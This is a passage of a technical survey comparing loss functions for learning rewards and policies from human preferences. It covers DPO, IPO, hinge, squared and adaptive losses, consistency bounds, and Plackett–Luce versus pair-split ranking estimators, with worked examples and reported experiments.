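The last row of the table also makes the two-stage method look better than it is, because it assumes that the first stage has learned the reward perfectly. A real reward model is itself a projection onto a limited family. Nika and colleagues restrict the reward and find an advantage for DPO, while Gopalan and colleagues restrict the policy and find an advantage for fitting the reward first. In a real system the reward and the policy are both finite networks, so neither analysis settles which method to use. They do suggest checking which network is weaker, and avoiding DPO when the policy is small and the data has very uneven numbers of comparisons.

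### Measured rankings

A natural test of preference training is whether the trained policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. Wills and colleagues report that *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that methods such as DPO often improve this measure, called preference accuracy, only modestly. They mention the influence of the reference policy as a possible part of the cause.

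The formula for the best penalised policy shows that a policy can prefer the worse response even when the loss works as intended. Suppose the reference policy gives the better response a probability of 0.01 and the worse one 0.10, and their true rewards differ by 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the exact solution multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by $e^{2}=7.4$, from 0.1 to 0.74. This policy is optimal for the objective, but it still prefers the worse response. With a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, and the policy strongly prefers the better response. Low ranking accuracy can therefore come from a strong penalty combined with a poor reference policy, not only from a defect in the method.

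Gopalan and colleagues later measured the same kind of ranking with three small open models, two from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. They trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested on RewardBench 2, a set of prompts with chosen and rejected responses. DPO raised the ranking accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters by 14% relative to the untrained model, and AuxDPO raised it by 32%. For Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, DPO lowered accuracy by 8% and AuxDPO raised it by 18%. DPO did much better when the training and test data came from the same source, raising the larger model's accuracy by 56%. The poor rankings thus seem to come largely from poor transfer to new kinds of prompts.

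AuxDPO gained more than DPO in all 12 comparisons, though another variant of DPO did better than AuxDPO in one of them. In a separate test, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It answered 25.4% correctly before preference training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO lowered the score in biology, economics, health, history and law. These results are consistent with the theory of restricted policies, but they don't isolate its effect, because AuxDPO also adds two adjustable numbers for every preference pair and could help for other reasons.

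### Current practice

The logistic loss on pairs remains the default for reward models. Lambert (textbook, 2026 print edition) calls it the canonical implementation and reports that many well-known projects have modified it without settling on a better practice. Pukdee and colleagues (2026) also call it the predominant approach.

The loss can be modified to use the strength of a preference. Annotators often rate responses on a scale, but most teams keep only which response was better. For its Llama 2 models, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap inside the loss, giving $-\log\sigma(u-m)$. In Lambert's illustration, a chosen response rated 5 and a rejected one rated 2 have a margin of 3. With a margin, the fitted gap no longer gives the probability of preference. If people prefer a response with probability 0.731 and every judgement of the pair has a margin of 3, the expected loss is lowest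 at a gap of about 3.5, while the log-odds are 1. The response that most people prefer still has the higher reward. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

Where answers are verifiably right or wrong, as in mathematics, some teams train *outcome reward models*. These apply the logistic loss to single answers labelled correct or incorrect, rather than to pairs, usually at every token (a word or word fragment). The score estimates the probability that an answer is correct, so it can be compared across prompts, unlike a Bradley–Terry reward. Teams can also ask a language model to judge two responses in words. Lambert reports that such judges tend to score lower than conventional reward models on reward-model benchmarks, although many teams use them to produce preference data.

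## Squared, hinge, proper and adaptive losses in place of the logistic

A designer can apply other convex losses to the reward gap $u$ between the preferred and rejected responses. When people prefer the first response with probability $p$, the expected logistic loss is minimized at the log-odds of $p$, as the previous section showed. Other losses are minimized at different values, so the choice of loss determines what the fitted gap estimates.

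| Loss | Formula | Best gap for $p>\tfrac12$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| Squared | $(1-u)^2$ | $2p-1$ | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-u)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row follows from the slope of the expected hinge loss. For gaps $u$ between −1 and 1, the expected loss is $p(1-u)+(1-p)(1+u)$, which has slope $1-2p$. If a majority prefers the first response, the slope is negative and the loss falls until $u=1$. Beyond $u=1$, only the dissenting judgements contribute, and the loss rises.

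These differences carry over to the policy. Suppose $\beta=0.5$ and the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time. If 51% of people prefer the first response, the penalised objective leads to a policy that gives it 52% of the time with logistic rewards, 51% with squared-loss rewards and 88% with hinge rewards. If 99% prefer it, the figures are above 99.9%, 88% and 88%. The hinge rewards are the same in both cases, so no adjustment of $\beta$ can recover the strength of the preference from them. The exponential loss estimates the same quantity as the logistic at half the scale, so halving $\beta$ gives the same policy as the logistic. However, it penalises large errors much more heavily. When the model scores the preferred response 3 below the other, the exponential loss is 20.1 and the logistic loss is 3.05.

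### Proper and strongly proper losses

A loss for a predicted probability $q$ is *proper* if its expected value is lowest at $q=p$, the true probability, and *strictly proper* if it is lowest only there. A reward model produces gaps instead of probabilities, so an increasing *link function* $\psi$ is needed to relate them, with $u=\psi(q)$. The table's formulas for the best gap are the links of the logistic, exponential and squared losses. The hinge loss has no link, because its best gap is 1 whether the preference probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

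Properness describes the minimum and says nothing about predictions near it. Shivani Agarwal (2018), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, calls a loss $\lambda$-*strongly proper* if

$$\text{excess expected loss}\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(p-q)^2$$

for all $p$ and $q$. To find $\lambda$, let $H(p)$ be the lowest expected loss when the true probability is $p$. For the logistic loss, $H$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and $-H''(p)=1/(p(1-p))$. The smallest value of this curvature is 4, at $p=\tfrac12$, so $\lambda=4$. The exponential loss also has $\lambda=4$. For the squared loss, the excess is exactly $4(p-q)^2$, so $\lambda=8$. This does not make the squared loss twice as good, because a quarter of the squared loss has $\lambda=2$ and the same minimiser.

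For the logistic loss, strong properness is Pinsker's inequality, the step that gave the calibration bound in the previous section. The rest of that proof works for any strongly proper loss whose link is zero at one half, so the drop in accuracy is at most $\sqrt{8\,\text{excess}/\lambda}$. With $\lambda=4$, this is the bound of Wills and colleagues.

Agarwal's own theorem concerns *bipartite ranking*, in which each item has a label, good or bad. The ranking error is the probability that a random good item gets a lower score than a random bad one, with half an error for a tie. Outcome reward models fit this description, with correct answers as the good items. If a share $g$ of the items is good, then

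$$\text{excess ranking error}\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2}{g(1-g)\sqrt\lambda}\,\sqrt{\text{excess surrogate risk}}.$$

The proof uses the fact that when the model puts two items in the wrong order, their true probabilities of being good differ by at most the sum of the model's errors on the two. Averaging over pairs then limits the excess ranking error to the mean absolute error of the predicted probabilities, divided by $g(1-g)$, and strong properness limits that mean error. With equal numbers of good and bad answers, an excess logistic risk of 0.02 limits the excess ranking error to 0.4. If only 10% of the answers are correct, the same excess risk gives an uninformative limit above 1.

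### How the hinge loss ties unequal responses

Bipartite ranking can also use pairs, by applying a loss to the score of a random good item minus that of a random bad one. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, credit Uematsu and Lee (2017) with proving that the hinge loss is inconsistent here. Even with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, its minimiser can have a higher ranking error than the lowest achievable.

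An example with three responses shows why. Suppose A, B and C are equally common, and are good with probabilities 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45. When A is paired with B, A is good and B is bad with probability $0.6\times0.5=0.30$, and the reverse happens with probability $0.5\times0.4=0.20$. So A wins 60% of the pairs in which exactly one of them is good. By the same calculation, B beats C in 55% of such pairs and A beats C in about 65%. These preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, because winners and losers are independent in the data.

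A gap of 1 minimizes the expected hinge loss on any single pair. But the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, so the three gaps cannot all be 1. Weighting the loss for each outcome by its probability and summing over the three pairs gives the following losses.

| Scores of A, B, C | Total expected hinge loss |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.390 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.310 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.285 |
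| 1, 0, 0 | 1.260 |

The scores in the last row minimise the loss, but they tie B with C although B is better. Widening the gap between B and C would lower the loss on that pair, but it would also push the gap between A and C further beyond 1, which would raise the total loss. The logistic loss has no such conflict here because its best gaps for the three pairs are consistent, with 0.41 + 0.20 = 0.61. A predictor that could score each pair separately would choose the majority's favourite under the hinge loss too, so the failure comes from combining this loss with a single score for each response.

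SLiC-HF, an alternative to DPO for training language models, applies the hinge loss to the log-probabilities of the two responses. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the hinge loss's gradient is zero once the gap exceeds the margin of 1, which limits how large a difference the model can learn.

### Guarantees for a restricted class of models

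Fisher consistency, which machine learning researchers often call Bayes consistency, has two limits even when it holds. It is asymptotic, as Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, point out, and it compares a model with every possible predictor, including ones that no network in use could represent. An *$\mathcal H$-consistency bound* addresses both. It applies to a particular class $\mathcal H$ of models, and requires for every $h$ in the class that

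$$\text{target risk}(h)-\text{best target risk in }\mathcal H\;\le\;f\big(\text{surrogate risk}(h)-\text{best surrogate risk in }\mathcal H\big)$$

for some non-decreasing function $f$.

Mao and colleagues prove that for ranking pairs no useful bound of this kind exists for many common classes. Their result applies to *equicontinuous* classes, meaning roughly that all the models in a class share a limit on how much the score can change between nearby inputs. Linear models and neural networks with bounded weights are examples. For such classes, if $f$ is continuous at zero, it must be at least 1 everywhere, which makes the bound trivial because no error rate exceeds 1. In bipartite ranking, $f$ must be at least one half. The result holds even when people are unanimous about every pair.

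Suppose two responses have features 0.01 apart, the reward can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and everybody prefers the first response. The largest reward gap in favor of the first response that the class allows is 0.01, which gives a logistic loss of 0.688. A model with a gap of −0.01 always ranks the pair wrongly, while the best model in the class always ranks it correctly, but their losses differ by only 0.01. Moving the responses closer together shrinks this difference further without reducing the error. The calibration bound in the previous section remains true because it measures excess loss against all predictors, not just those in the class. An unrestricted predictor could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the wrong model's excess is 0.698, which is too large for the bound to limit the loss of accuracy.

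In reward learning, such a pair could be two solutions to the same problem that differ in one digit. A deep network can still separate them if its reward can change steeply between similar inputs, but the theorem's condition rules out such steep changes.

Mao and colleagues propose letting the model abstain, at a cost $c$, on pairs closer together than a threshold $\gamma$. If $W$ bounds the weights of a linear model, the hinge loss then has a bound with $f(t)=t/\min(W\gamma,1)$. At $W\gamma=0.5$, an excess hinge risk of 0.02 allows an excess target risk of 0.04. The hinge loss can have this bound despite being inconsistent because the inequality also contains a *minimisability gap*, the difference between the lowest risk in the class and the average of the lowest risks on each pair separately. In the example with A, B and C, the separate minima add up to 1.21 but the best scores give 1.26,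 and more data would not close that gap.

The practical benefit of abstaining looks small so far. In an image-ranking test with the exponential loss, a network that never abstained ranked 8.33% of pairs wrongly. With a penalty of 0.1 per abstention, abstaining on close pairs lowered the average loss to 8.25%, a difference comparable to the variation between the three runs. With a penalty of 0.3, the same threshold for abstaining raised the loss to 9.73%.

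### Identity preference optimisation

When a policy takes the place of the reward model, the best gap also determines how far training moves the policy from the reference policy. Azar and colleagues made this the starting point of *A general theoretical paradigm to understand learning from human preferences* (2024). They consider a family of objectives, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives as

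$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ from a fixed distribution $\mu$ of opponents, and $\Psi$ is a non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average over opponents is the reward of $y$ minus a constant, and the solution is the same as DPO's.

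The log-odds grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1. For two responses, DPO's best policy changes their log-probability ratio by $\log(p/(1-p))/\beta$, relative to the reference policy. When $p=1$ this change is infinite for every $\beta$, so the penalty no longer restrains the policy. As noted earlier, when each pair has only one judgement, the observed $p$ for the preferred response is always 1. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts a second part of the argument, that fitting a separate reward model also regularises the problem, and that DPO's policies may become deterministic because it removes that step.

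Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets $\Psi(p)=p$, so the reward of a response is its average probability of winning against an opponent drawn from $\mu$, also known as its Borda score. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which takes the reference policy as the opponent, shows that the change in the log-probability ratio of two responses equals the difference between their Borda scores, divided by $\beta$. Borda scores differ by at most 1, so this change cannot exceed $1/\beta$.

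The best IPO policy has the usual exponential form, and its normalising constant cancels within each pair, as in DPO. The result is a squared loss on each comparison,

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

If people prefer the first response with probability $p$, it is $y_w in a fraction $p$ of comparisons, and a log-ratio of $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$ minimizes the expected loss. This is the rescaled squared-loss entry from the opening table. The table below gives the probability of the preferred response under each method's best policy when the two responses start out equally likely.

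| Preference $p$ | DPO, $\beta=1$ | DPO, $\beta=5$ | IPO, $\beta=0.2$ | IPO, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

Raising $\beta$ fivefold restrains DPO in the first three rows and has no effect in the last. The penalty restrains IPO in every row. A flexible IPO policy trained on one judgement per pair will still fit a 60% preference as if it were unanimous, but it will then give the preferred response 92% of the time instead of always.

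Because its target is bounded, IPO hardly distinguishes a preference of 0.99 from one of 0.999. It can also do little to make a good response more likely if the reference policy rarely gives it. With $\beta=0.2$ and two responses, IPO can multiply their probability ratio by at most $e^{2.5}\approx12.2$, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become at most about 12 to 1,000, even if everyone prefers the rarer response.

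IPO does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption, but the reward it assigns to a response depends on which responses it is compared with. The derivation of the squared loss requires both responses in each comparison to be drawn independently from $\mu$, and changing $\mu$ can change which response has the highest reward. In the previous section's example, a majority preferred A to both B and C, but the logistic fit ranked B first. IPO also ranks B first if each response is compared with one drawn uniformly from the three, with even odds when it is compared with itself, because A then wins 54% of the time and B wins 63%.

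### A separate scale for each comparison

Bounding the target treats near-certain preferences as a danger. Hong and colleagues begin from the opposite complaint, that the logistic loss makes rewards too similar when a preference is clear. They give every comparison its own scaling factor $\tau$ and minimise

$$-\tau\log\sigma(u/\tau)+\rho\,\tau,\qquad \tau_0\le\tau\le\tau_{\max},$$

over both the reward model and $\tau$. The formula comes from *distributionally robust optimisation*, which minimises the loss under the worst distribution within a set. Here an imaginary adversary chooses how much weight to give the two possible outcomes of the comparison, starting from equal weights, with a limit $\rho_0$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The factor $\tau$ is the Lagrange multiplier of that limit, plus a constant, and $\rho=\rho_0-\log2$.

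The derivative of the loss with respect to $\tau$ is $\rho$ plus the entropy of a coin with probability $\sigma(u/\tau)$. If $\rho=-0.325$, which is minus the entropy of a coin with probability 0.9, the best $\tau$ makes $\sigma(|u|/\tau)$ equal to 0.9, so $\tau=|u|/2.20$ unless this falls outside the permitted range. A comparison with a larger current gap therefore gets a larger $\tau$. If the preferred response is ahead, the push to widen the gap stays at 0.1, whereas under the logistic loss it falls from 0.27 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. The algorithm finds $\tau$ in a few Newton steps, then updates the reward model with an ordinary gradient step. The extra computation is small because the loss is strictly convex in $\tau$.

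The best gap is now $\tau_0$ times the log-odds for ambiguous pairs and $\tau_{\max}$ times the log-odds for clear ones. With the bounds 0.1 and 5 from Hong and colleagues' illustration and the same $\rho$, the boundary lies at a preference of 0.9. A preference of 0.8 gets a gap of 0.14 and one of 0.95 a gap of 14.7, compared with 1.39 and 2.94 under the logistic loss. These adaptive targets are rarely consistent across pairs. If people prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.8 each, the Bradley–Terry model implies 0.94 for A over C, and the adaptive targets are 0.14, 0.14 and 13.9. No reward function can meet all three, because the first two gaps sum to only 0.28, whereas the logistic targets can be met exactly. Using the adaptive loss therefore means giving up an exact fit to Bradley–Terry preferences in the hope of a reward that is better for training a policy.

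Hong and colleagues ran their main experiments on three simulated robots, with preference labels computed from the true reward. They ran each method with 10 random seeds and chose its settings either by the policy's true return or by the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Robot | Logistic, chosen by return | Adaptive, chosen by return | Logistic, chosen by accuracy | Adaptive, chosen by accuracy |
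|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 2,875 | 2,621 | 2,865 |
| Ant | 2,918 | 3,177 | 2,751 | 3,009 |
| Hopper | 1,325 | 1,692 | 745 | 1,135 |

In the two columns where reward models were chosen by return, the two methods' accuracies differ by less than one percentage point on every robot, but their returns differ by 6% to 28%. For the hopping robot, choosing the logistic reward model by accuracy instead of return reduced the return by 44%. These results are direct evidence that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can produce policies of different quality.

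Hong and colleagues added the scaling factor to DPO, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and used Claude 2 as the judge. A variant with a quadratic penalty on $\tau$ beat the initial model in 56.0% of dialogues, compared with 53.4% for ordinary DPO, although its preference accuracy was slightly lower. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, which has an extra setting, $\rho$, that needed careful tuning. On a summarisation dataset, the fitted factors rose with the annotators' confidence ratings, which were not used in training.

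### Curvature and distance from the best policy

Alekh Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse many of these losses together. Their framework covers methods that fit a policy to a fixed dataset by applying a loss to the gap between two responses' log-ratios relative to a base policy, usually the reference policy. If another proper loss replaces the logistic loss in DPO, the fitted gap estimates $\psi(p)$, where $\psi$ is the new loss's link.

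The benchmark $\pi^\star$ is a policy that minimises the expected loss on every pair at once, and the analysis assumes that the policy family contains one. It also assumes coverage, in the sense that the squared reward error on the responses of $\pi^\star$ is at most $C$ times the error on the data. If the loss is proper and has curvature of at least $c$, and a policy's excess risk is at most $\epsilon$, then

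$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi)\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}}+\frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c},$$

where $R$ bounds the size of the log-ratio gaps. Curvature enters first in the proof. A loss that curves strongly around its minimum rises quickly as the gap moves away, so a small excess risk implies a small mean squared error in the gaps. Coverage transfers this error from the data to the responses of $\pi^\star$, and the remaining steps convert it into a divergence between policies.

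The squared loss has constant curvature, while the curvature of the logistic loss, $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.045 at 3 and 0.0066 at 5. Nothing in DPO's loss keeps the gaps small, so $R$ can grow during training while $c$ shrinks, and both changes weaken the guarantee. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the squared loss is the better choice in terms of the bound.

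That conclusion depends on the benchmark, because $\pi^\star$ is different for each loss. With the logistic loss, Bradley–Terry preferences and the reference policy as base, $\pi^\star$ is the best penalised policy. The squared loss has a benchmark only if preference probabilities are linear in the reward gap, with $p=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$. If people prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each, the linear model gives A over C a probability of 1.3. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the linear model is less realistic than Bradley–Terry. For a given excess risk, the squared loss comes closer to its own benchmark, but the bound does not show that this benchmark is the policy a designer should want.

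### Logistic and squared loss on the same data

In a controlled comparison in the same paper, Agarwal and colleagues trained a T5 language model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using one preference dataset and either the logistic or the squared loss. They ran each loss with the reference policy as base (DPO and IPO) and with no reference policy in the loss, and tried three values of the scale parameter for each loss. They used Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the resulting summaries with those of the initial model.

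The squared and logistic losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. The logistic versions peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared versions kept their quality until the end of training. Including the reference policy helped slightly but consistently with the squared loss.

| At the end of training | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio gap, as an estimate of $R$ | 73.2 | 4.7 |
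| Curvature of the loss at that gap | 0.00066 | 2.0 |

The theoretical difference therefore appears in the measurements. A gap of 73.2 means the probability ratio of two summaries had changed by a factor of about $10^{32}$. DPO's scale of 0.1 reduced the gap to 7.3 inside the logistic function, where the curve is almost flat. Both losses made the preferred and the rejected summaries less likely, but the fall was mild with the squared loss and drastic with the logistic.

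The experiment does not establish that curvature was the cause. The squared loss also rises when a gap exceeds its target, whereas the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the same outcome would be expected from IPO's original argument. Testing a logistic loss corrected for mislabelling, which also has a finite best gap on unanimous data, would help to separate the two explanations. The collapse came late, and stopping DPO at 2,000 steps would have avoided it, so the experiment supports the squared loss mainly for long training on a fixed dataset. The evidence is also limited to one task, one small model and one automated judge.

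## Learning from rankings of three or more responses

The losses discussed so far take one pair of responses at a time, but annotators often rank several at once. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A designer can fit a reward to such rankings with the *full likelihood*, the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole ranking. Ouyang and colleagues instead used *pair splitting*, which replaces a ranking of $K$ responses with the $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons it implies and applies the logistic loss to each.

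### Two losses for one ranking

Suppose A, B and C have rewards 1, 0 and −1, and an annotator ranks them in that order. The reward gaps are the same as in the first section's Plackett–Luce example, so the ranking again has probability $0.665\times0.731=0.486$. Pair splitting instead multiplies the probabilities of the three comparisons, which gives $0.731\times0.731\times0.881=0.471$.

The second number is not the probability of any ranking, because the corresponding products for all six possible rankings add up to only 0.873. The missing 0.127 is the probability that three independent comparisons form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain.

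Pair splitting nevertheless converges to the true rewards if Plackett–Luce holds, because the model gives each pair its Bradley–Terry probability. For instance, A ranks above C in three of the six orders, and their probabilities add up to $0.486+0.179+0.216=0.881=\sigma(2)$. Each pair's expected logistic loss is therefore lowest at the true reward gap, so the true rewards minimize the sum over pairs. The dependence between pairs affects the estimate's precision.

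The two losses also push the rewards differently during training. Starting from equal rewards, the ranking A, B, C under the full likelihood pushes A up by 0.67, B up by 0.17 and C down by 0.83. Pair splitting pushes A up by 1, leaves B alone and pushes C down by 1. In the full likelihood, C loses two choices, one among three responses and one between two, while A takes part in only the first.

The amount of computation gives little reason to prefer either loss, because both need one reward for each response, and calculating those rewards takes most of the computation. However, the dependence between pairs did matter in OpenAI's training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted in one pass over the data, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together.

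### The information in a ranking

Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge if the Plackett–Luce model is correct and the reward is linear in known features. As the number of rankings grows, the errors of both methods approach a normal distribution, with a smaller variance for the full likelihood. Maximum likelihood generally has this advantage over other estimators that minimise an average loss.

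The size of the advantage can be worked out exactly when all $K$ responses have equal rewards. *Fisher information* is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, and its inverse is the limiting variance of maximum likelihood, up to the number of rankings. Summed over the responses, a choice among $m$ equal responses has information $1-1/m$. A ranking consists of choices among $K$, then $K-1$, and so on down to 2, so its information is

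$$\sum_{m=2}^{K}\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)=K-H_K,\qquad H_K=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K.$$

A single comparison has information 0.5, so the ranking is as informative as $2(K-H_K)$ independent comparisons spread evenly over the pairs. A similar calculation gives the variance when the ranking is split into pairs.

| Responses ranked | Pairs after splitting | Equivalent independent comparisons | Extra variance from splitting |
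|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 14% |

Splitting therefore loses fairly little information. The extra variance approaches 33% for very long rankings, but with nine responses a designer could offset it by collecting about 14% more rankings. When A, B and C have unequal rewards of 1, 0 and −1, splitting adds 0.5% to the variance of the estimated gap between A and B, and 9% to the variance of the estimated gap between B and C.

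A worse mistake is to treat the 36 pairs from a ranking of $K=9$ responses as independent data. The usual formula would then understate the variance of pair splitting by a factor of $(K+1)/3\approx 3.3$, which would make the confidence intervals too narrow by a factor of 1.8.

Long rankings are also harder for annotators to produce. Zhu and colleagues limit their analysis to small $K$ for this reason, and they cite a recommendation to ask for preferences over at most seven options. The longest InstructGPT rankings exceeded that limit.

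### Finite samples and simulations

The guarantees that Zhu and colleagues prove for a finite number of rankings favour the other method. With $\lambda=0$ and the norm used earlier for comparisons, the two error bounds are

$$\underbrace{C\,\frac{K^2}{e^{-4LB}}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}}_{\text{full likelihood}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{C\,\big(2+e^{-2LB}+e^{2LB}\big)\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}}_{\text{pair splitting}}.$$

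Here $n$ is the number of rankings and $LB$ limits the size of the rewards, as before. For $K=9$ and $LB=1$, the bound for the full likelihood is about 460 times larger than the other if the unspecified constants $C$ are equal. Zhu and colleagues attribute the worse dependence on $K$ to a loose proof. The full likelihood has the smaller limiting variance for every $K$ above 2, which supports this explanation. Neither bound is a good basis for choosing a method.

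Zhu and colleagues ran simulations that agree with the limiting theory. They drew the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional normal distribution and varied the number of rankings from 10 to 500, with $K=4$ and with $K=9$. Both estimators converged as the number of rankings grew. The full-likelihood estimator had the smaller error, and the gap was larger at $K=9$. The errors are plotted as curves, without a table of values.

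### When annotators do not rank from the top

All these results assume that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. Pair splitting relies on this assumption less than the full likelihood does, because it only requires the probability of each pair to follow Bradley–Terry. The full likelihood also requires the annotator to behave as if choosing the best response first, then the next best.

Suppose the annotator instead ranks from the bottom, picking the worst response with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$, removing it, and repeating with the rest. Every pair still has its Bradley–Terry probability, so pair splitting recovers the rewards. But the probabilities of whole rankings change. With the same three rewards, the order A, C, B now has probability 0.216 instead of 0.179. The full-likelihood estimate therefore converges to the wrong rewards, as the second row below shows.

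| How the annotator ranks | Full likelihood: gaps A–B and B–C | Pair splitting: gaps A–B and B–C |
|---|---|---|
| From best to worst | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| From worst to best | 1.00 and 0.90 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Best chosen with care, the rest ordered at random | 0.93 and 0.21 | 0.93 and 0.34 |

In the second row, the full likelihood's error of 0.10 in the gap between B and C would not shrink with more data. With 1,000 rankings of these responses, the random error in that gap would be only about 0.07, so the error from the wrong model would already outweigh any gain from the full likelihood's efficiency.

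The last row describes an annotator who picks the best response and then orders the rest at random. Both methods then underestimate how much better B is than C, because half of the random orderings put C ahead of B. A designer who suspected this could recover both gaps exactly by keeping only the first factor of the Plackett–Luce likelihood, the choice of the best response. The efficiency theorem is therefore a weak reason to switch from pairs to the full likelihood unless someone has checked how annotators produce their rankings. One check is to fit the reward with each method and see whether the estimates differ by more than sampling error.

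### Rankings in direct preference optimisation

A loss that scores a whole ranking at once is called a *listwise* loss, and the full Plackett–Luce likelihood is the standard example. It also works for fitting a policy directly. Rafailov and colleagues' substitution replaces the reward of the response in place $k$ with

$$s_k=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{(k)}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{(k)}\mid x)},$$

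and the normalising constant $Z(x)$ again cancels. The loss for one ranking becomes

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}.$$

This loss is the ordinary DPO loss when there are two responses. With more, it depends on how annotators rank in the same way as the full likelihood for a reward model does. As with DPO, the gaps can grow without limit if each prompt has only one ranking.

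### A correct order as the target

Rankings also allow a different target. A designer may care less about the size of the rewards than about putting the responses in the right order, and may have only scattered comparisons from which to learn it. Duchi and colleagues study this problem for search engines, where a query corresponds to a prompt and the results to responses. A model gives each item $i$ a score $\alpha_i$ and sorts the items by score. A judgement assigns a weight $Y_{ij}\ge0$ to "item $i$ is better than item $j$", with zero for pairs it does not cover. The target loss adds up the weights of the preferences that the scores contradict:

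$$L(\alpha,Y)=\sum_{i\ne j}Y_{ij}\,\mathbf 1[\alpha_i\le\alpha_j],$$

apart from a rule that stops a tie from counting twice.

Duchi and colleagues show that finding the order with the lowest expected loss is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of items. The difficulty comes from populations whose average preferences contain cycles. Every order then contradicts some majority, and the best order minimizes the total weight of the preferences it contradicts.

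If the target is NP-hard to minimise, it probably has no Fisher-consistent convex surrogate that is easy to minimise. Minimising a Fisher-consistent surrogate also minimises the target. A computer can minimise most convex functions to high accuracy in polynomial time, and high accuracy is enough here because the target takes only finitely many values. Such a surrogate would therefore let a computer solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This argument matters more for search engines than for annotators who rank a few responses, because a computer can try all 362,880 possible orders of nine responses.

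### A failure without cycles

One might hope that convex losses work when preferences have no cycles and the right order is easy to find. Duchi and colleagues define a stronger condition, called *low-noise*. The net weight of A over B is the average weight of judgements for A over B minus the average weight against. The condition requires that if A has a positive net weight over B, and B over C, then the net weight of A over C is at least the sum of those two net weights.

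A proof in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) uses a set of pairwise judgements that meets this condition. A beats B in 25% of all judgements, B beats C in 1%, A beats C in 50% and C beats A in 24%. The net weights are 0.25 for A over B, 0.01 for B over C and 0.26 for A over C. The best order is A, B, C, which contradicts only the 24% of judgements that put C above A.

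Minimising the logistic loss gives A a score of 0.79, C a score of 0 and B a score of −2.47. The model ranks C above B, although B won every comparison between the two. B lost all its comparisons with A, whereas C won about a third of its comparisons with A. Under Bradley–Terry, this is strong evidence that C is better than B, and it outweighs the rare direct comparisons.

The same failure occurs with any convex decreasing loss $\phi$ that has a negative slope at zero. Suppose the minimum had the right order, and let $s$ be the steepness of $\phi$ at the gap between B and C. At the minimum, the upward and downward pushes on each score must balance.

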